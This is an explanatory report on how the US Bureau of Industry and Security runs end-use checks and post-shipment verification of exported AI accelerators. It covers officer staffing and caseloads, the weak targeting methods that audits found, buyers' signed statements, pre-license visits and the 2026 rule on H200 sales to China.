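# End-use checks and post-shipment verification of exported AI accelerators

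## What end-use checks are and where they fit in chip export control

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign company that wants to buy, or has already received, goods under US export control. The officials try to establish whether the company is genuine and whether it uses, or will use, the goods as declared in the paperwork. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs these checks. BIS also licenses exports of dual-use goods, which are commercial goods with military uses, and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on who may ship what to whom. *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide from Commerce's International Trade Administration, describes the aim of a check as finding out whether a party to a transaction is "a reliable recipient of U.S. items".

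End-use checks predate the controls on AI chips. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, published an audit of them in March 2020, more than two years before the first of those controls. The legal basis for the checks is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the department to investigate and conduct checks outside the United States. Under the EAR, Bureau of Industry and Security officials must act abroad with due care and, as far as possible, within the host country's law.

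### AI accelerators and the reasons for controlling them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computations. Training and running a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time. An accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, so it does this work far faster than a laptop's general-purpose processor. The best-known accelerators, such as Nvidia's H200 and B300, descend from graphics chips, and the industry still calls them graphics processing units, or GPUs. Buyers seldom receive them loose, because manufacturers typically mount eight of them in a server. A data center then links hundreds or thousands of servers so that they can work on one task. An official who visits a buyer therefore sees server cases and has to infer which chips are inside.

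The US government restricts these chips because it believes computing power can provide a military advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, lists the uses the agency fears, including developing better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms.

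The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first restrictions on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and has changed them several times since. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company operates elsewhere, according to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy for some chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a move from presumed denial to case-by-case review for sales to China of chips such as the H200, on conditions that include third-party testing in the United States. Some accelerators can therefore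 reach China lawfully with a license, and end-use checks are meant to catch those that are shipped without one.

### From chipmaker to data center

An accelerator may change hands four or five times between the chip designer and the data center. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer, usually in Taiwan, fabricates it. A server maker buys the chips and builds them into servers. It may sell the servers directly to the company that will run them or to a distributor, which resells them. A freight forwarder moves the servers, and the buyer installs them in its own data center or in space it rents in someone else's.

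US prosecutors described one alleged diversion route in a case made public in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a US manufacturer often assembled servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to a company in Southeast Asia. Up to that point the route looks like ordinary trade. The prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian company then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China, while false records named the company as the end user. The government still has to prove this, but the allegations show how paperwork can hide who actually receives the servers.

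*Part 748*, the part of the EAR on license applications from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines the end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. It also defines the purchaser, which contracts to buy the item; the intermediate consignee, which takes possession only to pass it along; and the ultimate consignee, which is the principal party abroad that receives it. One company can be purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user at once, but a freight forwarder or other intermediary can never be the end user. These definitions fit data centers poorly because many of them rent out computing power, and a customer in another country can use a server without ever possessing it. BIS's rule of November 2026 addresses this problem separately by requiring a license for chips that will supply large amounts of remote computing to companies with headquarters in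 China and other embargoed countries.

A chip export license is permission from BIS to export to named parties, often with conditions. One license can cover many shipments while it is valid.

Transshipment and diversion are easy to confuse. Transshipment means routing goods through an intermediary country on the way to another. It is a normal part of commerce, and the EAR treat goods that merely pass through a country as an export to their final destination. Diversion means moving exported goods to a user, place or purpose that the US government did not authorize. Smugglers often use transshipment to disguise diversion, but goods can also be diverted within a single country. If a Malaysian company sells its servers to another firm in Malaysia, the sale is an in-country transfer under the EAR and can require a license, just as an export can. A reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign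 country to another, can also require one. The rules also cover accelerators made outside the United States if the factory used specified US technology or equipment, as practically all makers of advanced chips do.

### Before the license or after delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes two kinds of end-use check, which its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* distinguishes by timing. BIS carries out a pre-license check while a license application is pending, when it can still refuse the sale, to find out whether the prospective buyer is real and reliable. It carries out a post-shipment verification after the export to find out whether the buyer lawfully received the goods and is using them as declared. By then, BIS can at most discover a loss and act against those responsible.

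BIS has no opportunity to make a pre-license check on most exports, because the exporter needs no license and so files no application for the check to inform. The U.S. Postal Service's *532 Export Licenses* explains that only a relatively small percentage of US exports need a BIS license, and that the need depends on the item's technical characteristics, destination, recipient and end use. BIS can, however, make a post-shipment verification on goods that left under a license, under a license exception (a standing permission for certain exports that meet set conditions) or with no license requirement.

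For AI accelerators, this gap was large for a long time. A server needed a license if it was going to Shanghai or to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore, but in practice it did not need one if it was going to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing across the world, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule and did not enforce it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries did not take effect until November 19, 2026, with an exclusion for US-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

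An inspector also has less to check when a shipment has no license. A licensed buyer has accepted written conditions, and the inspector can check each one. For an unlicensed shipment, the inspector has only the shipping papers, the buyer's own account of what it is doing, and the general prohibitions in the EAR.

### The five steps of a check

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives the fullest public description of how a check runs. The auditors found that BIS had no end-to-end written procedure and pieced the sequence together from interviews with BIS staff, so the table describes how staff say the work goes.

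| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Export compliance specialist | Searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for high-risk shipments, end users and destinations, then proposes checks for approval |
| Scheduling | Specialist, with the official who will travel | Notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit with the US embassy |
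| Inspection | Export control officer, special agent or Sentinel team | Visits in person, collects evidence and sends it to the specialist |
| Documentation | Specialist, then supervisor | The specialist records the result and a recommended rating within five days; the supervisor reviews the file and closes the check |
| Reporting | Specialist | Follows up on any check that did not end well |

The specialists are analysts in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis. They choose the target and keep the file, but they do not make the visit. Export control officers, who are BIS agents living abroad at US diplomatic posts, make most of the visits. There are eleven such positions. Sentinel teams of special agents based in the United States travel to countries that no officer covers. The supervisor who sets the final rating is therefore not the person who saw the servers, and has to rely on the written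 file for what that person saw.

Every check ends in one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the end user is complying with the license terms and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means the official found signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion. "Unverified" means the official could not complete the check, for example because the company refused to cooperate, could not be found, or the official could not determine what had happened to the goods. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the company faces further scrutiny and, in some cases, is placed on a public list.

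Most public evidence on how well these checks work covers controlled goods in general, and accelerators make up an unknown share of those goods. BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks between October 2021 and September 2023, and the 2026 audit concentrated on the 676 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus, examining 157 of them. AI chips come up only in passing, as the subject of a rule change that specialists learned about by email. The findings about BIS's own staff, records and software probably apply to accelerators too, since the audit describes one process and one case-management system for all end-use checks. The proportions of good and bad ratings are a less reliable guide. A rack of AI servers should be easier to trace than a box of ordinary electronic parts, because it is expensive and bulky and needs a building with a great deal of power and cooling. But it is also worth far more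 to a smuggler, who can afford to spend more on hiding the loss.

### An invented shipment

Suppose that in December 2026 a Malaysian-owned data center operator in Johor, across the strait from Singapore, orders 100 eight-accelerator servers from a US server maker through a distributor in Singapore. Because of the new rule, the seller applies to BIS for a license, and the application must disclose every party to the sale.

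A specialist reads the file and notices that the operator registered as a company only eight months ago and has never imported anything comparable. The specialist proposes a pre-license check and a supervisor approves it. The US embassy and the Malaysian government agree on a date, and an export control officer travels to Johor. No servers have arrived yet, so the officer looks at the building, its power supply and its cooling, asks who the customers will be, and reports that the business appears genuine. The supervisor rates the check favorable. BIS grants the license on condition that the servers stay at that address.

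The servers leave a US factory, pass through Taiwan and Singapore, and arrive in the spring. Some months later, a specialist selects the shipment for a post-shipment verification, and the five steps begin again. This time the specialist asks the exporter for the face of the license with its conditions, the electronic export record, the air waybill, the invoice and, if possible, a description and pictures of the product. The officer takes these documents to Johor and compares them with the equipment in the racks.

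If all 100 servers are there and running the declared work, the officer recommends a favorable rating, and no further action is needed once the supervisor agrees. If 40 are missing and an invoice shows they were sold to a broker in Hong Kong, the rating is unfavorable. If 40 are missing and the manager says only that they were sent out for repair, the officer may suspect diversion but cannot say where the servers are. Under BIS's definitions, the result could well be "unverified", the same rating a company gets when nobody answers the door.

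If the operator had placed the same order in December 2025, the seller would in practice have needed no license. The specialist would have had no application to read, and no officer would have gone to Johor before the servers arrived. BIS would have noticed the shipment, if at all, only as one of the millions of shipping records that specialists search by hand.

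## The officers, their caseload and how they choose what to check

A small group of people makes most of the visits. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 (October 2021 to September 2023), BIS had eleven export control officers and one export control analyst abroad, in ten locations, three of which it opened in 2022. Two Sentinel agents supplemented them. BIS gave these figures in its reply to the 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which covered the same two years.

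### Eleven officers and their territories

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the same eleven officer positions and the analyst in its public description of the program. Each officer covers a region and prepares guides to the trade controls of countries in it, so the guides roughly show who works where.

| Post | Positions | Countries in the post's guides |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 officers | China, South Korea |
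| Hong Kong | 1 officer | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Taipei | 1 officer | None listed |
| Singapore | 1 officer | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi | 1 officer | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai | 1 officer | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul | 1 officer | Turkey |
| Frankfurt | 2 officers | EU member states, Switzerland |
| Helsinki | 1 officer | None listed |
| Ottawa | 1 analyst | None listed |

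The guides do not formally divide territory, and an officer may well visit countries missing from the list. Part of the list is out of date, since Taiwan still appears under Hong Kong although Taipei now has its own officer.

Coverage for AI accelerators is thinnest in the region that most concerns the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In its November 2026 rule, BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Of the eleven officers, only the one in Singapore lives in any of these countries, and that officer also covers Australia. No post has a guide for Thailand or Indonesia. BIS lists Brazil among the countries that no export control office covers, so a check there depends on a Sentinel trip or on other US officials.

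China has more officers, though few for its size. An advocacy group complained to the White House in March 2025 about reports that BIS had just two inspection officers for all of China, according to Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025). That count matches the two positions in Beijing but leaves out the one in Hong Kong.

### What the new money has paid for

BIS's funding has swung sharply since early 2025. The letter that Axios reported was a protest against a cut of more than a tenth of the bureau's budget. Less than three months later, the administration asked Congress to raise the budget from $191 million to $303 million, the largest increase in the bureau's history. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) counted 12 officers overseas, including the Ottawa post, and called that "far too few to enforce export controls worldwide". BIS wanted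 18 more. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told a House subcommittee that the money would raise the total to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, $44 million more than the year before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. That is about 40% of the increase the administration had sought. Enforcement funding rose from $87 million in fiscal 2025 to $122 million in fiscal 2026. The first figure comes from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), testimony by David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of enforcement, and the second from Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026).

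Kessler's July 2026 testimony also has the most recent count of staff abroad. He asked Congress for enough money to raise the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas "from 25 to 65". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists the same increase, 40 additional export control officers, in its summary of the fiscal 2027 request, so the 25 are probably export control officer positions too. If so, the fiscal 2026 money has roughly doubled the size of the program on paper.

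Kessler did not say how many of the 25 were already at their posts, and the recruitment notices suggest that many were not. The International Trade Administration's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer* (2026) advertised a post in Kazakhstan in March 2026. A second notice, the agency's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job* (2026), was open for a week from May 27 and listed Paris, Panama City, Riyadh, Johannesburg and Seoul. Applicants had to be federal employees already, qualify as criminal investigators and be able to obtain a Top Secret clearance. The first tour lasts two years and can be extended to five. Someone who applied in June and had to move a family abroad may have barely started work by December. BIS probably still had about a dozen experienced officers abroad in mid-2026, with money for about 13 more who were being hired or had just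 arrived.

None of the six advertised posts is in Southeast Asia, but the May notice allows the hiring official to send a recruit wherever the need is greatest, so an officer could still be posted to Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok. Of the named posts, Riyadh has the clearest connection with AI chips, because the United States has agreed to let Saudi Arabia invest in advanced American semiconductors under security conditions. The post in Kazakhstan looks more like a response to the diversion of goods to Russia.

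It is also unclear how many people the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has lost while hiring. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 describes "a major ramp-up in Export Enforcement personnel" during 2026. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren put losses across the Commerce Department at roughly 20% of staff. She had no separate figure for BIS and asked for one. Both statements can be true, since an agency can recruit agents while its licensing staff shrinks, but a new officer in Seoul is less useful if nobody in Washington has time to choose what to check.

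Some members of Congress want to set a minimum number of officers by law. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced a bill in July 2025 that would require at least 20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). The reason, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June 2026, is that one officer often covers several countries and dozens of countries have none. In December 2024, after investigating how American chips reached Russian weapons, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had also concluded that BIS lacked the money and up-to-date technology it needed to enforce its controls.

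### About three visits a week

The 2,988 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 average 1,494 a year, or about 136 for each of the eleven officers. The officers' own average was lower, because Sentinel agents and other US staff made some of the visits.

In fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, up from just over 1,440 in 60 countries the year before. Export control officers made about 88% of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620 visits. That averages 147 for each of the eleven positions, or about three a week after allowing for leave and holidays. The work involved varies by post. An officer in Hong Kong can reach a dozen trading companies by subway, while the officer in Singapore may need a flight and a host government's cooperation to see one data center in Thailand.

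Besides inspections, the officers' duties listed by the International Trade Administration include investigating violations, training foreign officials, helping host countries write export control laws, briefing embassy staff and supporting trade fairs. With this other work, three checks a week leave little time for each check. That may be enough to establish that a small distributor exists and has the parts it ordered, but a hall with several hundred AI servers takes longer. The section on the visit itself covers how much an officer can confirm there.

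Of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, made after delivery, and only 54 were pre-license checks. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license check for every 565 applications. A buyer of AI servers who needs a license can therefore normally expect officials to decide on the paperwork alone.

Sentinel agents and other officials carried out the remaining 12% of checks, about 220 in fiscal 2025. Sentinel agents come from the same force that investigates export crimes inside the United States, so every trip abroad takes them away from those cases. The force is also short of people. In its 2025 request, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the average load at 23 cases per field agent, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations.

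Visits are fairly cheap. The same request set aside about $19.5 million for overseas enforcement. Spread over the 30 officers that BIS hoped to have, that is about $650,000 a year per officer, or about $4,400 a visit if they make 147 visits a year each. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the budget line may not match the officers' costs exactly. But a single eight-accelerator server sells for several hundred thousand dollars, so a visit costs little compared with the goods it is meant to protect. The main constraint is having enough trained people in the right places.

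At the fiscal 2025 pace, 25 officers could make nearly 3,700 checks a year and 65 could make more than 9,500, but someone would still have to decide where to send the officers.

### How specialists choose their targets

Export compliance specialists in Washington make that decision, and the 2026 audit is the best evidence of how they make it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General set out to assess how BIS detected and prosecuted violations of the controls on Russia and Belarus. The auditors had to drop the assessment of prosecutions because BIS had opened 290 cases in the period and closed only seven, too few to judge. A case generally takes four or five years.

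For the first half, the auditors examined 157 of the 676 files: all 38 checks rated unfavorable, all 94 rated unverified, and 25 favorable ones chosen by judgment. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks and the supervisors who had approved them. The sample is good for finding out what BIS did when something went wrong, but it is a poor basis for percentages about end-use checks in general, because 84% of its files had bad or inconclusive outcomes, against about 20% of the 676. The findings on targeting depend less on the sample, since they come mostly from the interviews.

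The choice of what to check is supposed to follow a BIS document that sets out priorities and guidelines for deciding which transactions are high-risk. BIS updates it from time to time. Most of the specialists either did not know about it or did not use it. Supervisors said they checked entries in the case system for accuracy, but they did not mention checking whether a proposed target fitted the priorities.

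The specialists had no common method, so each had devised their own. Some researched the trading history of the companies in a shipment and looked for past violations, while others did not describe doing so consistently. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. None had carried out a risk assessment for the region they covered. They also kept no records of the analysis behind their choices, so nobody could later work out why they had picked one shipment over another.

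The software also made it harder to choose which shipments to check. Specialists ran queries in several export databases, compared the results by eye and tracked candidates in spreadsheets. A senior BIS official likened the search to "finding a needle in a haystack". The case-management system was old and had been built for tracking investigations. It could not merge data from different sources, suggest targets or import a selected shipment, so specialists retyped the details. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain databases and worked from spreadsheets that colleagues gave them.

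BIS had known about much of this since at least March 2020, when the same auditors found that specialists used different methods, that some checks did not match the targeting criteria, and that BIS did not regularly screen unlicensed exports for prohibited parties. BIS agreed to write standard procedures. The auditors later found that the resulting guides explained how to enter data in the case system but were not detailed enough to help a specialist find a high-risk shipment.

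This time BIS accepted the recommendations to define a targeting method, train staff in it and build a systematic process with red flags and trend reports. It rejected a proposed study of the cost of automation, saying it was already working on automated tools and would introduce them as funding allowed. The auditors accepted that answer. In February 2026, Peters also named advanced analytics among the bureau's hiring and spending priorities. Given what happened after 2020, there is reason for some caution about these promises until BIS can show a working system.

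### Which of these faults matter for AI chips

The auditors studied goods bound for Russia, which differ from AI accelerators in ways that affect the search. Russia's suppliers often want ordinary electronic parts that thousands of traders sell in small lots. BIS and its allies had a list of 50 high-priority items by February 2024, and many legitimate buyers also need them. AI accelerators come from a few designers and fall under a few export classification numbers, and a typical order is worth millions of dollars. That leaves fewer shipments to search, and even a specialist with a spreadsheet should be able to pick out most of the large ones by value and classification.

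The lack of risk assessments probably applies fully to checks on AI accelerators too. A specialist deciding whether to check a new operator in Johor or an established one in Frankfurt needs a way to compare them, and the auditors found none. BIS has now made this kind of judgment about whole countries by naming five in its November rule. That helps, but a specialist can't use it to decide which of many buyers in Malaysia to visit first.

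The look-back period matters more for accelerators than for most goods, because a smuggler earns the most from a chip while it is new and scarce. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved repacking servers soon after they reached Southeast Asia. A specialist who checks transactions from several years ago may find a diversion too late to recover much. But checking only the past few months can miss diversions, because a buyer can keep its servers until after an inspection and then sell them. A sensible rule would probably be to visit a site early and return later. The priorities document sets no look-back period, so each specialist chooses one.

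Another gap in shipping records, which the audit does not discuss, is that US export filings cover only goods that leave the United States. When a factory in Taiwan builds a server and ships it straight to Malaysia, American rules may well apply, but specialists have no American export filing to search. BIS has to learn of the sale from a license application, the seller, a foreign government or intelligence. The license requirement of November 2026 should help, at least when buyers comply with it.

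The auditors found that specialists received updated lists of product codes as printed copies. The controls on AI chips change so often that a specialist using last year's list could search for the wrong products without noticing.

BIS has published warning signs that could make the search more systematic. The fiscal 2025 report from the Bureau of Industry and Security lists guidance of May 13, 2025, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which is addressed to sellers. The signs in it include:

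- a new customer that began buying advanced chips only after the controls of October 2022
- a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the equipment

Older red flags in the EAR apply to any product, and several fit AI servers well:

- a buyer who is reluctant to say what the goods are for
- an order that does not suit the buyer's line of business
- an offer of cash for an expensive item that would normally involve financing
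- a freight forwarder named as the final destination
- a refusal of routine installation, training or maintenance

A computer could look for some of these red flags, since shipping records can show when a company first imported advanced chips and an address can be matched against a list of freight forwarders. Others depend on a seller noticing and reporting them, as when a customer turns down installation. At the time of the audit, BIS's systems could not target checks by either kind of red flag, so specialists had to look for each one by hand.

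### The argument over the one percent

BIS and its auditors disagree about how many checks are enough. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General calculated that officers check less than 1% of the items exported each year, and concluded that this "does not provide assurance" that the checks reduce the threat. It recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check.

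BIS refused. It said the comparison with all US exports is misleading, because most exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, don't need national security inspections. The number of checks also depends on how many officers it has and where they can get access. BIS argued that a fixed number would be arbitrary and would tempt staff to rush visits to meet it. It added that almost 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks had ended without a favorable rating, which it took as proof that the checks worked.

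The auditors were not persuaded and asked BIS to reconsider. They pointed out that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan, so it has little basis for objecting to targets in principle. They also argued that if resources are short, BIS has more reason to find out how many checks it needs and to focus them on the riskiest shipments.

BIS is right that the percentage of exports checked is a poor measure, since inspecting soybeans would raise it without improving security. But BIS's own figure of "almost 20 percent" doesn't settle the matter either, because it combines 38 unfavorable ratings with 94 unverified ones. Only about 6% of the 676 checks found signs of a violation, and in another 14% the officer could not complete the check. Being unable to find a company is a bad sign, but it is a different result from catching a diversion.

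A success rate also doesn't prove that the specialists choose targets well unless it is compared with the diversion rate among similar shipments. Suppose 6% of checks find a violation. The specialists are choosing very well if only 1% of similar shipments are diverted, but no better than chance if 6% are. BIS could find out which is true by having officers check a modest random sample of shipments each year and comparing the results with those of the chosen targets. The auditors did not propose this, though they found that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much end-use checks improve compliance. The random sample would use some visits on buyers who are almost certainly honest, a real drawback when each officer makes only about 147 a year.

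For AI accelerators, a more useful denominator would be the number of places abroad that hold large quantities of controlled chips, because servers arrive in bulk and one visit can cover a hundred or more. If the officer in Singapore used a third of an average year's visits to check AI data centers, the officer could see about 49 sites once or 24 sites twice. Whether this is adequate depends on how many such sites the region has and how quickly servers can disappear between visits. BIS could estimate the number of sites from license applications and sellers' records.

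BIS can redirect its checks as priorities change. After Russia invaded Ukraine, checks linked to Russia and Belarus rose from 174 in fiscal 2022 to 502 in fiscal 2023. The existing staff could make a similar shift toward AI chips, but they would have less time for Russia's suppliers and everything else they check.

### When Congress required a check on every supercomputer

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998 left the specialists no choice about which fast computers to check in about 50 countries, including China, India, Russia and Israel. It required the Commerce Department to carry out a post-shipment verification on every computer sent there that exceeded 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. Lawmakers were reacting to reports that American machines had reached nuclear weapons laboratories in Russia and China.

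The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the export controls on computers in 1998. It found that inspection visits helped detect and deter physical diversion, but that officials usually did not verify what the computer was being used for. Some countries did not allow the visits, even though the law required officials to inspect every machine.

The threshold also became outdated. Within a few years, ordinary business computers exceeded 2,000 million operations per second, so a rule meant for supercomputers covered machines of little military interest. A similar law for AI chips would need regular increases in its threshold, or inspectors would spend their time on obsolete equipment.

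A universal requirement would still be more practical for AI accelerators than it was for computers in 1998, provided that Congress applied it to sites rather than individual chips and exempted small sites. Officials in the 1990s had to trace machines one at a time, whereas most accelerators sit in large groups in buildings that are hard to hide. Congress could, for example, require a yearly visit to every site above a certain size in the five countries that BIS has singled out. The cost would depend on the number of sites, but BIS would need more than one resident officer in Southeast Asia and some arrangement for Brazil, where it has no staff.

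## Before the license: buyers' statements and pre-license checks

BIS rarely visits a buyer before granting a license, so it has to rely on the documents in the application, and much of their information about the buyer comes from the buyer. The exporter collects the buyer's signed statement, describes the deal and files an electronic application. Officials in Washington then judge whether the account is believable.

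### What the buyer signs

Part 748 of the EAR provides for two main documents. For most destinations, the exporter needs a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser from the companies receiving and buying the goods. For mainland China, the exporter usually needs an End-User Statement from the Chinese government instead.

| | Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser | Chinese End-User Statement |
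|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The company receiving the goods and the company buying them both sign | China's Ministry of Commerce, at the importer's request |
| When BIS requires it | Most license applications, with some exceptions, such as sales to most foreign governments | Licensed sales to China worth more than $50,000, and licensed computers of any value |
| What it contains | The intended use, the signers' line of business, and promises about resale and reexport | The importer, the end user, the goods and the declared use, under the ministry's seal |
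| What follows if it is false | Penalties for the signers, and for an exporter who knew | Loss of the license, and penalties for companies that knew; none for the ministry |

One AI server costs far more than $50,000, so practically every licensed order for China needs the ministry's statement.

The signer of the companies' own statement chooses from a short list of plans for the goods. It can say it will use them itself, build them into another product, resell them in the same country or reexport them to a country it names. It certifies that the facts are true to the best of its knowledge and promises to tell the exporter promptly if they change. It also agrees not to resell the goods or send them anywhere that US rules do not allow.

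A data center operator that rents its servers to a customer in Shenzhen can truthfully state that it will use the goods itself, so both of BIS's 2026 chip rules deal with such customers separately.

### What a signature is worth

The Bureau of Industry and Security makes the buyer's certifications part of the EAR, so a buyer who breaks them violates US export rules as well as its contract with the seller. The exporter must give the name and address of every party to the deal. If it is unsure whether someone counts as a party, it should name them anyway and explain their role. A license obtained without disclosing these facts is void.

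The Export Control Reform Act allows severe penalties. A person who willfully violates the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal and cut a company off from US goods.

These threats work best on companies with something to lose. A ban could ruin a cloud company in Singapore that buys American hardware every year. But a shell company registered for one purchase has no American assets and expects no future orders, and its directors may live in a country that will not extradite them. The buyers most likely to lie are therefore often the ones the penalties deter least.

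The Chinese ministry's statement has a different weakness. The ministry is part of the government whose armed forces the United States is trying to keep from using these chips. Its seal is decent evidence that the importer exists and that Beijing knows about the purchase, but it does little to show that the chips will stay out of a military laboratory.

Signed statements are still worth collecting because they record what the buyer claimed on a particular date. An officer who later finds servers missing can compare those claims with the facts, and a prosecutor can show that somebody lied. False end-user claims recur in the criminal cases on AI chips. But on the standard form, the buyer gives only the company's address and the country of use, and there is no space for serial numbers. Even an honest statement records only what the buyer planned when signing it. If the imaginary operator in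 Johor signs in December and 40 of its 100 servers leave the building in June, the statement won't show that they left.

### How a pre-license check runs

A pre-license check begins when someone reviewing an application wants to know more about the buyer. BIS can decide that a check is needed, and so can the departments of Defense, State and Energy, which also review applications.

Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the timetable for reviewing license applications, and part 750 of the EAR implements it. BIS has nine days after registering an application to complete its initial processing, which normally means sending the file to the other departments. They have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce reviews the case, and a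 department that objects to the chair's decision can appeal to higher committees and eventually to the president. The government should settle an application or send it to the president within 90 days.

A pre-license check pauses the government's 90-day deadline. BIS must request the check within five days of deciding that it is necessary and must analyze the result within five days of receiving it, but the order sets no deadline for the visit itself. An officer may need weeks to arrange the visit and reach the site. That time doesn't count toward the 90 days, but the exporter has to wait and may lose the sale. Anyone who wants the sale to go through quickly therefore has a reason to prefer a decision based on documents alone.

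### What an officer can learn from an empty hall

The officer visits before the servers arrive, and so is mostly testing whether the buyer could plausibly do what it has declared. Officers have no full written procedure, so they probably differ in how thoroughly they check. For an AI data center, a careful officer would check at least four things.

The simplest check is whether the business is real. The officer can find out whether the company occupies its stated address, whether it has staff who understand the equipment, and whether the landlord and neighbors know it.

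The officer can next check whether the site has enough power and space for the order. An eight-chip H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts. The 100 servers in the Johor example would need about a megawatt, plus power for cooling, and would fill 25 racks at four to a rack. If the operator's electricity contract is for 200 kilowatts, it can run fewer than 20 of the servers it has ordered, and the officer should ask where the others are going.

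Ownership can change which licensing policy applies. A Malaysian company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese for chip controls, and BIS presumes that it will refuse the company a license. Corporate registers show direct shareholders but may not show who lent the money for the servers or who controls a shareholder in another jurisdiction. Much of the ownership research is therefore better done by analysts in Washington before the officer travels.

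The last question is who will use the computing power. The operator should be able to produce contracts, or at least serious correspondence, with customers. This answer is the hardest to judge because a legitimate new data center may have few signed customers. Still, a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on servers with no idea who will rent them needs to explain where the money came from.

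The officer reports the findings to the people reviewing the license application. A good result makes approval easier but does not guarantee it. If the check turns up problems, BIS can refuse the license or attach conditions, such as a fixed address for the servers. Before a refusal becomes final, BIS must normally explain it to the applicant and allow 20 days for a reply.

A well-prepared smuggler can still pass a pre-license check by renting a real data hall with adequate power and showing it to the officer, then resell the servers after they arrive. The check is much better at catching buyers that do not exist or could never use what they have ordered, so it is a fairly cheap way to screen out careless front companies.

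### The January 2026 rule: certifications for the H200

For sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review only for chips below two limits. One concerns total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

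1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The limit is 21,000. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and is still subject to a presumption of denial. The other limit is 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory. The H200 reaches about 4,800.

To qualify, the exporter must certify many facts. The table lists the main ones and how BIS could test them.

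| What the exporter certifies or supplies | Where the information comes from | How BIS could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip performs as described | An independent US laboratory | The laboratory has already tested a sample |
| China and Macau receive at most half as much computing power, in chips of that model, as US customers | The exporter's sales records | An audit in the United States |
| The sale will not delay orders from US customers | The exporter's order and production records | An audit in the United States |
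| No military or weapons use, and no blacklisted party | Largely the buyer | Intelligence, ownership research, a visit |
| The buyer screens its own customers | The buyer's description of its procedures | A visit and a look at customer files |
| Names of remote users from China and seven other places | The buyer | Customer files and network records |
| Physical security at the site | A description of the site | A visit |

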